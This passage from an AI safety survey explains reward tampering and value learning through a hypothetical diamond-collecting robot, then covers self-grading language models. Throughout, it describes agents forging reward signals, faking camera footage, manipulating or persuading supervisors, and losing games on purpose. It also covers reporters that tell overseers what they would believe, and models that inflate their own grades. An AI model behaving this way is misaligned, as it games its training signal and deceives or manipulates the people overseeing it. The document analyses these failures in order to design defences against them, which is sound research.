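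The example is favourable because the agent can see the position it wants. If it had wanted to stand second from the left, the same translation would give the new second position a value of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. It isn't clear that the agent's designers would want half a point for standing in the middle. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc, limits it to a certain class of small models and says it would take too much computation for large ones.

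In model-utility learning, engineers could retrain the classifier on the original examples whenever the world model changed. Demski considers this an advantage because it needs no new labels and no translation between models. But each time the classifier is retrained, it might learn *L*. For example, a robot whose first classifier counted diamonds could have one that counts the supervisor's records after an upgrade.

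### Reporting what a person would believe

Designers could also leave the world model's variables alone and train the model to answer questions. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted footage looks best. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or alter the camera. If the AI predicts the resulting footage correctly, it must in some sense represent what happened to the diamond.

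Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are confident of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly about plans nobody can understand.

Two reporters would do equally well in this training if people made no mistakes in the training data. A *direct translator* finds the quantities in the AI's model that correspond to the diamond's location and puts them into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the AI's plan and the predicted footage. They give the same answers whenever people understand what is going on. If the training data contains human mistakes, the human simulator does better because it reproduces them.

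A human simulator differs slightly from a classifier that reads the supervisor's records. It could model the supervisor's present judgement, which would score ten rocks at 0 even if the robot planned to change his mind. But it would still score Camera at 10 if he couldn't understand the robot's thousands of motor commands and had to rely on the picture.

Christiano and colleagues try to rule out the human simulator in several ways, and look for a counterexample to each:

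- A trusted person could operate the building, try to fool other people and then supply the correct answers. This defeats a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that makes the best possible inferences using human concepts. Such a reporter would catch every trick a person could devise and still miss one that relied on physics nobody understood.
- Designers could penalise complicated reporters, since simulating a person seems complicated. But the difficulty of simulating a person stays fixed while the AI's model grows, so translation may eventually become the more complicated task.
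- They could penalise reporters that take a long time to compute an answer. The direct translator can reuse inferences the AI has already made, and Christiano and colleagues find this more hopeful. It fails if simulating people is easy enough on the training examples.
- They could penalise reporters that rely on the predicted footage, which the AI computes last. But what people will believe can be settled before the truth is. A thief who has already altered the camera, and who will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice, leaves the diamond's fate open and the observer's belief certain.

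The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* also discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state. A bad reporter could vary its answers without making them any more truthful, by using that state as a source of random numbers and describing some possible world consistent with the footage.

These counterexamples show little about how often training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that still work for AI systems far more capable than people. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find. Either one could score well on every question the robot's engineers can check, so the engineers couldn't tell from a good score which one they had.

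### Looking for the person instead of the diamonds

*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal from a research programme under Wentworth, assumes an agent much like the robot, with a separate planner and a world model trained only to predict. The world model must represent the people around the agent in order to predict them. The paper proposes finding one of those people, the *operator*, in the model and inferring what the operator is trying to achieve, without using labelled examples of the goal.

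An "Agentometer" would search the model for anything that behaves like an agent, and another program would recognise the operator. A "Utiliscope" would then weigh possible utility functions *U* by

2^*g* × 2^(−*K*),

where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for *U*, and *g* measures how well the operator does by the standard of *U* compared with someone behaving at random. If one random way of behaving in 1,024 would do better, *g* is 10.

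Suppose the supervisor is the operator, and "he wants diamonds delivered" takes 40 bits to describe and has a *g* of 10. "He wants high numbers in his log" might take only 35 bits. But he keeps writing 3 when he could write any number, so a quarter of random behaviours would serve that goal better, and its *g* is 2. The weights are 2^(−30) and 2^(−33), which makes the first goal eight times as likely as the second. The supervisor's behaviour can therefore help distinguish the two goals even when his labels fit both.

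But the method needs a reliable way to find the operator in the world model. An operator-recogniser trained on labelled examples could make the same kind of mistake as a diamond classifier. Engineers must also replace the operator's behaviour in the model with other behaviours and predict the results, and the proposal's contributors say it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify all the computations in a neural-network world model. The Agentometer might pick out a chess program, or even a thermostat-like device, instead of the operator because it pursues a simpler goal more effectively. If the model's concepts differ greatly from human ones, a preference for short descriptions could favour strange utility functions.

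The contributors had implemented only a very small example. By the end of the project, one thought the main problem was that learned parts of the agent might pursue their own goals, and another doubted that this kind of architecture would lead to general intelligence. A commenter asked whether engineers with tools this good would need the formula at all, since they could show the AI footage of the operator and see which set of preferences became active in its model.

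### Whether value is a variable in the world model

Wentworth and Byrnes disagree about where an agent's values are, which affects what engineers should look for. Wentworth thinks an agent learns a model of its reward function, and that what it values is a latent variable in this model. This variable doesn't change to match every reward, so the agent can expect a large reward from a drug without valuing the drug, as in Byrnes's cocaine example.

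Byrnes places the value function outside the world model. He locates the world model in the cortex and the value function in the striatum, beneath it. An adult's world model may also include a model of their own value function, but he distinguishes this model from the value function itself, as one would distinguish a representation of an arm from the arm.

He pressed Wentworth on how values affect decisions. If a flag connects one latent variable to the planner by marking it as the value function, something has to put the flag on that variable, and the model might lack a suitable one. Wentworth replied that he still had many questions, but his best guess was that the part of the world model that deals with values has a lot of built-in structure. Wentworth also changed his mind on a related point, concluding that neither people's values nor their estimates of those values can directly control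 each decision, because people sometimes do things that they can tell, even at the time, go against their values.

Byrnes's question about the flag is the same as the robot engineers' question about *D*, and built-in structure can resolve it only if someone knows what to build. His distinction also suggests that the engineers could mistake the robot's belief about its goals for the function that scores its plans. They might find a variable for "what I want" in the robot's world model, change it from diamonds to rocks and see no change in what the robot carries, because the same function would still score its plans.

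### Rewiring the planner

Wentworth's own proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", appears in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Engineers would use interpretability (or transparency) tools to find the AI's concept of the intended goal and the part of the AI that searches for plans. They would connect the search directly to the concept, so they wouldn't need a reward signal to teach the AI to want the goal.

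The proposal assumes that the AI has concepts similar to people's and a general search process that engineers can point at a new target. Wentworth expects engineers would have to write the target in the AI's internal language, since a single ready-made concept may not be enough. They would probably need to repeat the operation during training. He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

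Most of the debate in the comments was about the search. One critic argued that a trained system can't practically examine vast numbers of plans, so much of its skill must lie in which few it generates. Another said that if someone changed the chess program Stockfish's goal to having as many pawns as possible, its tables of winning endgames would be useless. Wentworth answered that some shortcuts work for any goal. For example, the straight-line distance through a maze, ignoring its walls, helps with reaching any destination. He also said that engineers need to redirect only the outermost search, because it sets the smaller problems that the other searches solve. The first critic accepted that a system could work this way but still expected real ones to be more specialised.

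Part of this dispute doesn't apply to the diamond robot, because its engineers wrote the planner as a separate component and know where it is. They would still have to retrain the value function, which has learned to estimate progress towards the old goal. How well this worked would depend mostly on whether they had connected the planner to the world model's variable for diamonds or to a variable for something that usually accompanies them.

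### How reliably probes find a concept

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that a capable AI's world model would tend to form a separate module. This module would contain many smaller ones, which would share a consistent format and stand for concepts people recognise. If so, engineers who learned the format could interpret the whole world model at once.

Most recent evidence comes from language models, and much of it concerns one concept, whether a statement is true. Researchers often look for a concept with a *linear probe*, which multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a learned weight and adds up the results. To find truth, they train the probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. The probe is therefore a classifier that takes the model's internal state as input, and the labelling argument applies to it.

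*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that a good test score can be misleading. Probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer onwards. But when the statements contained a "not", probes from layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds. An engineer who had tested only statements without a "not" would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

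Earlier work had found similar failures, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites them as a reason to judge probes mainly by how they perform on unfamiliar kinds of data. Studies from 2025 disagree about how well probes perform on such data. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that combining several didn't make them generalise reliably. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical variations and question answering, but it warns that these probes probably capture the overlap between what is true and what people widely believe.

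For the robot, this is the overlap between *D* and *L*. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) offers some hope of separating them. It uses statements now known to be false that people in some historical period believed. A probe that distinguished these from statements people at the time also considered false pointed in a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's. The models therefore seem to represent what people in an era accepted separately from what is true, although, according to the study, truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

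Engineers could use the same approach with cases in which people labelled something wrongly and later found out. If the supervisor used to mistake quartz for diamonds, data from those days can distinguish a variable that tracks the actual diamonds from one that tracks his original records. But the engineers rely on corrected labels to tell them apart, so a variable for "what people concluded after investigating" still fits. They also can't include mistakes that nobody has discovered.

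Probes for dishonesty have similar limits. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes earlier deception probes that performed well in several settings, though their developers did not yet consider them robust. It explores whether probes work better when they target the character a model is playing.

These tests are all easier than what the robot's engineers need the probe to do, because researchers choose the statements in a test set, while a planner would tend to find the probe's errors, as it does with a learned reward model. The engineers could let the planner search against a probe in simulation and then inspect the highest-scoring plans by hand. They would catch a plan that holds a picture in front of a camera, but they would mistake a plan whose effects they couldn't understand for one that delivers ten diamonds.

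## Treating reward as evidence about what people want

The labelling problem arises when engineers treat the supervisor's records as the definition of the goal, but they could treat them as evidence of what people want instead. The robot would start out unsure what people want, and every record, instruction and grade would help it find out. It would know that it receives a grade and would learn from it, but it would not value the grade itself. Similarly, someone who wants a warm room reads the thermometer but gains nothing by raising the reading with a match.

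### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gives this idea a formula. The agent has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule that says how probable each one is, given everything the agent has seen and done. It chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

*V*(*a*) = Σ_*h* *P*(*h* | *a*) Σ_*U* *P*(*U* | *h*) *U*(*h*).

Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations up to the end of the job. The first probability is how likely that history is if the agent takes action *a*. The second is how likely each candidate *U* is to be the right one, given that history.

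Suppose the robot considers two candidates for what people want: diamonds in the goal area (80 per cent) or rocks there (20 per cent). Suppose too that the engineers have found the right variables in the world model, so that each candidate counts objects on the floor and not shapes in the picture. The plan Program leaves the goal area empty, which both candidates score as 0, so Program scores 0 whatever number arrives from the grading computer. The number could shift probability from one candidate to the other, but it is never added to the score. This protection depends on the list of candidates. If the list included "people want the number to be high", forging the number could again raise a plan's score.

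The formula also gives the agent a reason to learn, which the current-reward-function agent lacked. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* uses the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose each is equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and asking the customer lowers the score by 0.1. If the drone scores its plans with its present beliefs, each destination is worth 0.5 even after the customer has answered, so asking lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.4. Dewey's formula scores each future with the beliefs the drone would have in that future, so asking first is worth 0.9.

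The post also notes that the inner sum is a single number for any complete history *h*, so it could be written *W*(*h*). Dewey's agent is therefore an observation-utility agent with one fixed, complicated function *W*, and it is only as safe as the rule for *P*(*U* | *h*) used to define *W*.

No real agent can consider every history to the end of the job, so it must approximate, which causes a further problem. An agent that looks only *N* steps ahead would want to change itself to look *N* − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then *N* − 2, so that its later selves care about the same stretch of the future as it does now.

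### When the agent can influence the evidence

The agent learns what people want from what they say and do, and it can affect both. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski calls an agent's motive to edit its own utility function the easy problem of wireheading, because an agent that scores plans with its current function has no such motive. The *hard problem of wireheading* arises when the goal is to satisfy a person. Designers have to define a measure of how much the person likes a plan, and the agent can usually manipulate whatever measure they choose.

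In the Supervisor plan, the agent persuades the supervisor to count rocks. This either changes what is good or only corrupts the evidence about it, depending on what the engineers meant by "what people want".

"What people want" could mean what the supervisor wants when the job ends. Persuading him then makes rocks valuable, so ten rocks score 10. It could also mean what he wanted before the robot spoke to him. The robot can't change that by talking to him, so his later enthusiasm for rocks is unreliable evidence of it. Ten rocks then score only 0.2 × 10 = 2, less than the 2.4 the robot expects from three diamonds. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If the owners need rocks from Wednesday, a robot that follows what they wanted on Monday will keep bringing diamonds. Hibbard's penalty on changing people's values had the same problem, since it couldn't distinguish manipulation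 from teaching.

Even after the engineers settle on Monday's wishes, the rule for reading the evidence has to be right. Suppose the robot can collect either 3 diamonds or 10 rocks in a day, and it asks the supervisor which he wants. If it takes his answer at face value, and he says "rocks" with probability *p*, its expected score is

10*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 7*p*.

An honest question gets the answer "rocks" one time in five, so it is worth 4.4. A leading question that raises the probability *p* of that answer to 0.4 is worth 5.8, and a conversation that always ends with "rocks" is worth 10. The robot therefore gains from any pressure that makes him more likely to say "rocks".

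Now suppose the robot knows how the leading question works. A supervisor who wants rocks always says so, and one who wants diamonds gives in and says "rocks" a quarter of the time. An answer of "rocks" then leaves the robot only 50 per cent sure, and ten rocks are worth 5 to it. The leading question is worth

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8,

which is less than the 4.4 from asking honestly. The robot now has a reason to avoid putting pressure on the supervisor, because pressure makes his answer less informative. But it needed an accurate figure for how often he gives in, and he is unlikely to know that figure himself.

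*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether the agent would expect to gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites people's brains. The robot that takes answers at face value would press the button because it would expect to gain from doing so.

### Learning processes that an agent cannot rig

Armstrong calls an agent's incentive to steer its own learning *motivated value selection*. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) establishes when this incentive affects certain types of agents and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers an agent that learns its reward function while pursuing it, and defines two conditions that the learning process should meet.

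A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy doesn't change the reward function it will end up with on average. The honest question meets this condition. The robot gives rocks a probability of 0.2 before asking. Afterwards it will be certain of rocks one time in five and certain of diamonds otherwise, so the average probability is still 0.2. Taking the answer to a leading question at face value doesn't meet the condition, because it raises the average to 0.4.

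A process is *uninfluenceable* if the agent is only finding out facts that its actions can't change. Each possible world *μ* fixes how probable each reward function *R* is, and the agent's history *h* matters only as evidence about which world it is in:

*P*(*R* | *h*) = Σ_*μ* *P*(*R* | *μ*) *P*(*μ* | *h*).

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10, while medicine is worth 1. Which condition holds depends on what the child believes about the parents.

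| What the child believes | Kind of learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

In the last row the child isn't learning anything. It chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and it asks the mother.

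The middle row needs a short proof. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain that banking is right in every world it might be in, including this one. If it asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning makes medicine right in this world. Both can't be true, so the right career depends on which parent the child asks rather than on any fact about the world.

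An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its reward function rewards a win for that side. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because it can then earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

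A riggable process can lead an agent to give up value by every standard it is considering. Suppose an ordinary day yields 1 diamond and 9 rocks, while a day that starts with an hour of persuasion yields no diamonds and 8 rocks. The second day is worse whether people want diamonds or rocks. But the robot that believes whatever the supervisor says values the second day at 8, because the persuasion will have made it certain that people want rocks. It values the ordinary day at only 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.6, using its current probabilities of 0.8 for diamonds and 0.2 for rocks.

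Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in expectation if the set of possible worlds is large enough. An engineer can check a design for both properties, but still has to find a learning process that has them and also learns the right thing. For example, an agent that was certain from the start that people wanted rocks would have both properties, even if people wanted something else.

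### Allowing only actions that leave the evidence honest

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, try to get the same protection by restricting what the agent may do. A person with the true utility function *u* looks at the state *s* and issues an *inner reward* *ř* = *u*(*s*). The agent never sees this number. It receives

*r* = *d*(*ř*),

where *d* is a *self-delusion function* that stands for any distortion on the way. If nobody has tampered, *d* leaves the number alone. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 10, *d* turns every number into 10. In this model the true utility function doesn't change, so persuading the supervisor counts as a distortion.

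The agent has two sets of beliefs about its grade. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will receive the grade *r* in state *s*. *C*(*r* | *s*) is the combined probability of all the candidate utility functions that give *s* the value *r*. An agent that simply learns from its grades and maximises expected utility has the same motive to forge them as a reward-predicting agent. When it receives a 10, it discards every candidate that doesn't value the present state at 10, so the state is worth 10 under every candidate that remains. The expected utility of any action therefore equals its expected grade.

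In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, such an agent manipulates its own evidence. The agent assigns a probability of one third to a utility function that rewards losing. It loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1, which makes that function the only one that fits the evidence, and so it gets the maximum score.

The remedy is to allow an action only if *B*(*r* | *s*) = *C*(*r* | *s*) for every grade and every state the action might lead to. The grades the agent expects must match those implied by its beliefs about what people want. With its probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, the robot would sort the four plans as follows.

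| Plan | Grade the robot expects to receive | Grade its candidates predict | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 3 (80%) or 0 (20%) | 3 (80%) or 0 (20%) | Yes |
| Program | 10 | 0 | No |
| Camera | 10 | 0 | No |
| Supervisor | 10 | 10 (20%) or 0 (80%) | No |

The main theorem says that within the allowed actions, expected utility reduces to

*V*(*a*) = Σ_*s* *B*(*s* | *a*) Σ_*u* *C*(*u*) *u*(*s*).

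The grade no longer appears in the agent's objective. The agent tries to reach states that are good according to its present beliefs about *u*, so it gains nothing by shifting those beliefs. In the chess example, losing now scores −1/3, so the agent avoids it. The proof relies on allowed actions leaving the agent's beliefs about *u* unchanged on average, although the grade it receives can change them. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change anyone's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

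An agent programmed to maximise the reduced formula directly, updating *C* after each grade, would expect its later selves to pursue different goals. It would therefore have a reason to stop itself from learning, like the robot that barricaded the door. The constrained agent plans with the beliefs it will have after the next grade, so it has no such reason.

The designers need beliefs *B* and *C* that agree whenever nobody has tampered. They also need candidate utility functions that evaluate the world outside the sensor, since some utility functions would directly reward a deluded state. They don't have to list the actions that count as tampering or work out from the agent's internal state whether its sensors are intact. The theorem doesn't rule out accidental self-delusion, because some distortions pass the test. Everitt and Hutter assume that an agent with no motive to delude itself won't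 do so by chance.

They tested the design on a toy problem with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor: a working one, one that reversed the sign of the reward, one stuck at −3 and one stuck at 3. The agent could go straight to any state. A reward-maximising agent always chose a state where the sensor was stuck at 3. The constrained agent first had to work out the probabilities of ten candidate utility functions from its predictions about reward, and two well-chosen states with working sensors were enough for this. In most settings, the constraint then excluded every state with a faulty sensor.

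This confirms little beyond the algebra, because the agent took one action, received one reward and knew exactly where each action led. Everitt and Hutter list two open problems: longer tasks, and how well the result holds if *B* and *C* agree only roughly. The second seems more serious for the diamond robot. Two learned estimates will never match exactly, so its engineers would have to tolerate some difference, and a planner would search for the highest-scoring plan within that tolerance.

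### Learning about wishes that the agent cannot change

The 2021 revision of Everitt and Hutter's study of reward tampering describes two ways to build an uninfluenceable learner. Each puts the reward function in a different place, where the agent can't influence it.

A *direct learning* agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed but hidden fact and everything the user says as data about it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goal while helping to achieve it, works this way. In the causal diagram, no path leads from the agent's action to the hidden function. The user's data affects the agent's score only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative. This conclusion holds under roughly the same three conditions that the TI-considering agent needed, applied to the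 user's data instead of the reward function.

In the grid puzzle, neither current-reward-function agent has a reason to seek out the user's tile. The direct learner goes there as soon as it can, if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. A direct learner can also prepare for a correction it expects. For example, the diamond robot would hesitate to spend two days on a ramp if it suspected that its supervisor was about to ask for rocks.

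The difficulty is specifying the *likelihood function*, which gives the probability of each thing the user might say under each possible goal. The agent never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn the likelihood from experience, and the designers have to write it. In the leading-question example, a robot with the right likelihood asks honestly, while one that assumes the supervisor never gives in to pressure has a reason to press him. Designers often assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally. Everitt and Hutter point out that this assumption doesn't fit data the agent has corrupted, since a manipulated person may not behave rationally. A wrong likelihood can also make the agent treat a genuine correction as uninformative and ignore it.

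A *counterfactual* agent avoids this problem by pursuing the reward function it would have been given if it had followed a safe policy chosen by its designers. The robot's safe policy might be to stand silently by the door until the supervisor's evening visit. If he would then have asked for diamonds, the robot pursues diamonds, and nothing it says to him can change what he would have said to a silent robot.

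The agent can learn to make this prediction from experience if the supervisor's instructions have stable causes that work the same way in both cases. But it will miss any correction the supervisor makes only because of something the agent did. If the robot truthfully reports that the rocks contain a valuable ore, and the supervisor then asks for rocks, the robot carries on with diamonds, because he would not have asked for rocks if it had stayed silent. Everitt and Hutter add that both kinds of learner can need a lot of computation, and that nothing stops either from using unpleasant ways to learn faster, such as interrogating the user by force.

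*Value learners & wireheading* describes a cruder version, in which the agent uses a model that leaves out the agent's own influence on its goals to predict how those goals will be updated. The model doesn't have to be right. If the agent believed the model, it would not press the magic button to change its goals, but it would still want to learn. The post admits that this looks like doublethink.

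Everitt and Hutter also propose a safeguard in case the learning process is faulty. The agent can plan as if nobody will change that process, just as a TI-ignoring agent plans as if nobody will change its reward function. It then has no motive to stop people from replacing the process with one that always returns the current reward function. This safeguard seems worth adding to any of the designs above, since each depends on something the designers could easily get wrong.

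### Asking a person to judge each action

Paul Christiano suggested giving up the search for a utility function. An *approval-directed agent* takes whichever action a person would rate most highly at that moment. Demski sees this as the same approach that solved the easy problem. The approval-directed agent puts the person's present judgement inside the planner, just as the observation-utility agent does with its reward function. If asked today to rate the plan "talk the supervisor into counting rocks", the supervisor would rate it badly, even if he might be pleased with the rocks tomorrow.

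*Stable Pointers to Value II* raises two objections. First, a real person can't rate every action, so the agent needs a learned model of the person's ratings, and it isn't clear why anyone should trust that model. The labelling argument also applies to this model. Second, the agent may perform worse than one that plans ahead. If the supervisor doesn't see why the robot should stack crates on Monday, he will rate crate-stacking poorly, even if it would double the deliveries by Friday.

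*Approval directed agents* replies that such a system could be much smarter than its overseer. If the agent makes billions of small decisions each second, each rating can be the one the overseer would give after thinking about that decision in depth. The ratings could also assume that the overseer had powerful computers, many assistants and hindsight. The agent could advise the overseer on how to judge, or oversee a more capable successor. These measures would improve the overseer's judgment, but they would also make the ratings more hypothetical, because nobody can check what the overseer would have said after a year's thought about one movement of a robot's arm.

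### Separating the question from the action

Approval alone doesn't stop tampering if the person rates an action after the agent takes it, because the action may already have affected the rating. The person could rate every proposed action before the agent takes it, but this would be very slow. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a faster method. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks the person about the other, and training uses only the person's answer.

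Suppose the robot chooses between Work and Program equally often. The supervisor's approval is 3 for Work and 0 for Program, and this version of Program adds 10 to whatever rating the supervisor gives. In ordinary training, the supervisor rates the action the robot took, so Work gets 3 and Program gets 10, and the robot learns to tamper. With separate draws, the ratings look like this:

| Action the robot takes | Rating when asked about Work | Rating when asked about Program |
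|---|---|---|
| Work | 3 | 0 |
| Program | 13 | 10 |
| Average | 8 | 5 |

Tampering has raised both averages by 5. The difference between them is still 3, as it would be with honest ratings, so training favours Work. Uesato and colleagues prove that for policy gradients the average update is the same as without tampering. This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognise Program as tampering, as long as he thinks less of it than of Work.

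The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whatever the question was. Uesato and colleagues say that many realistic kinds of tampering don't meet this condition, and the tampering in Supervisor is one of them. Once the supervisor has been persuaded to want rocks, he gives 10 to "persuade him and deliver rocks" and still gives 3 to Work. If a share *q* of the ratings comes after he has changed his mind, the rocks plan averages 10*q* against 3 for Work, and training favours it once *q* passes 0.3. Decoupling would therefore discourage persuasion if the robot seldom persuaded anyone and the effect wore off. If one conversation changed his mind for good, *q* could pass 0.3 without the robot ever persuading him again.

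Uesato and colleagues tested the method with neural network policies in REALab, a 3D simulated environment built for studying tampering. A program that took long-term consequences into account, but had no information about tampering, provided the ratings. Across a broad range of agent designs, standard reinforcement learning led to tampering, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still did the task well. Uesato and colleagues believed this was the first experimental study of tampering incentives in deep reinforcement learning.

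The method also has a Q-learning version, which needs a correction because the agent asks about some actions more often than others. Without the correction, the agent can still end up tampering. The experiments are good evidence that decoupling works when its assumption holds. They don't test the objection about planning, because the program that gave the ratings already knew which actions would lead to good results later, and a human supervisor often wouldn't.

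### Pride as a model for approval

Byrnes returned to approval-directed agents in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (March 2026). IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, the family of training methods Christiano proposed for building such agents. Byrnes doesn't think those methods would produce very capable AI, but he wants to keep the idea of approval.

He restates Demski's two objections in terms of scale. A person in ordinary life considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so a useful AI might need billions or trillions of judgements. A learned copy of the supervisor could supply them, but it would be limited to the supervisor's knowledge. If an AI inventing new technology considered a plan that relied on a concept unfamiliar to the supervisor, the copy would have no basis for judging it.

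Byrnes then suggests that people already work partly this way. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval and could get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But Alex imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan, so it seems bad to Alex as soon as he thinks of it, even if the real Hugh would never find out. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", which makes people feel good when they see themselves as the kind of person someone they admire would want them to be.

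The example shows that an intelligent agent can have a motive of this kind, but not that the motive is strong. Byrnes accepts that other considerations may outweigh it. The motive also works only if Alex is right about what Hugh values. One commenter asked what would correct Alex if the approval he imagined drifted away from what was actually good. Byrnes answered that he had no plan for aligning AI and was studying people to learn what kinds of motivation are possible. For the diamond robot, the same question is what would correct the planner's copy of the supervisor. The real supervisor could correct it by giving new verdicts, but the robot can influence that evidence.

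## What language models do when they can predict or set their own grades

The diamond robot has a world model, a planner and a reward function, and its engineers decide how to connect them. A language model is usually a single network. The same weights store what it has learned about the world, itself and its graders, and no separate component scores its plans. During reinforcement learning, the grader runs outside the network, in the training software. After training, there may be no reward signal.

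Engineers can't make a language model score predicted futures with its current reward function, because the model has no planner that could use it. They can choose the model's training text, what its reward depends on, and what it can access while it works. Changing the training text had uneven effects in experiments by Tice, Hu and their colleagues. Other researchers have let models set their own reward, or have observed what models do when they can only guess what a grader wants.

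A model may act in ways its grader rewards for several reasons. It may have a *habit*, such as always claiming success, that was rewarded in training. It may want a high grade for its own sake, which researchers call a *terminal* motive, or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining, which is an *instrumental* motive. A model acting from habit would keep claiming success even after learning that its grader now rewarded modesty, while a model with either motive would become modest. To tell a terminal motive from an instrumental one, researchers would have to make the grade useless for anything else and see whether the model still pursued it.

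### A model that sets its own reward

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting gave two small models direct control of their reward. They call this a *self-grading* decision process. In a state *s*, which consists of the prompt and the conversation so far, the model's action is a pair (*y*, *g*), where *y* is a response and *g* is the grade between 0 and 1 that the model gives it. The designers care about the response's true quality, *R*\*(*s*, *y*), but the model's reward is *g*. Setting *g* is like the robot's option of writing a 10 into the memory cell where its reward arrives, except that here the designers have made it an ordinary action.

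Africa and Ting prove a lemma about a wider class of agents, whose reward depends on an observation instead of the true state. *Task actions* affect the observation only by changing the state. The lemma has three conditions:

- Some other action manipulates the observation so that it brings the highest possible reward, 1.
- No task action brings more than *r*_task on average, where *r*_task is below 1.
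- The manipulating action is available in every state.

Like the hedonistic agent that rewrites its utility function, an agent that always manipulates earns the maximum, 1/(1 − *γ*). An agent that does the task once and manipulates ever after earns at most

*r*_task + *γ*/(1 − *γ*).

The difference is at least 1 − *r*_task, which is above 0, so manipulation is always the better choice. If honest work earns 0.2, each honest step leaves the agent at least 0.8 worse off than manipulation would.

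The discount *γ* cancels out of the difference, so the result holds even for an agent that cares only about its next reward. Cohen considered such short-sighted agents promising because they would have to give up some immediate reward to find out how to tamper, but a model that grades itself would not have to give up any.

The lemma assumes that manipulation is never detected and has no other downside. It also describes what an optimal agent would do but doesn't show that training produces such an agent. When a model grades itself, a good summary with a grade of 1 gets the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1, so the reward stops favouring the good summary but gives the model no reason to write a bad one.

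To see what training would do, Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have about 8 and 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures the overlap in wording with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

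The experiment had three conditions. In Control, the model only answered, and its reward was an external score of the answer. In Honest, the model answered and then graded itself, but its reward was still the external score. Selfgrade used the same prompts as Honest, but the model's own grade was its reward.

Llama's summaries showed the largest effect. In Control, reward and accuracy both ended near 0.20, but in Selfgrade, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. Africa and Ting measure *grade inflation* as the average self-grade minus the average accuracy. In Selfgrade it reached about 0.92 on summaries but only about 0.20 on film reviews. They suggest that the certain reward from a high grade is more attractive when a model is unsure how good its answers are.

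Decoupling the grade from the reward reduced inflation but did not eliminate it on summaries. In Honest, inflation was still about 0.55 on summaries, while it was near zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews. Africa and Ting attribute the remaining inflation on summaries to overconfidence that the models already had. Part of it may come from the scale, since a good summary can share few words with the reference. The link between grade and reward would then account for the other 0.37 or so of the original inflation.

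Mistral inflated its grades in Selfgrade but still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the manipulation as two sources of reward that add up. But correct answers earn nothing extra in Selfgrade once the grade is at its maximum, so Mistral may just have kept an ability it already had.

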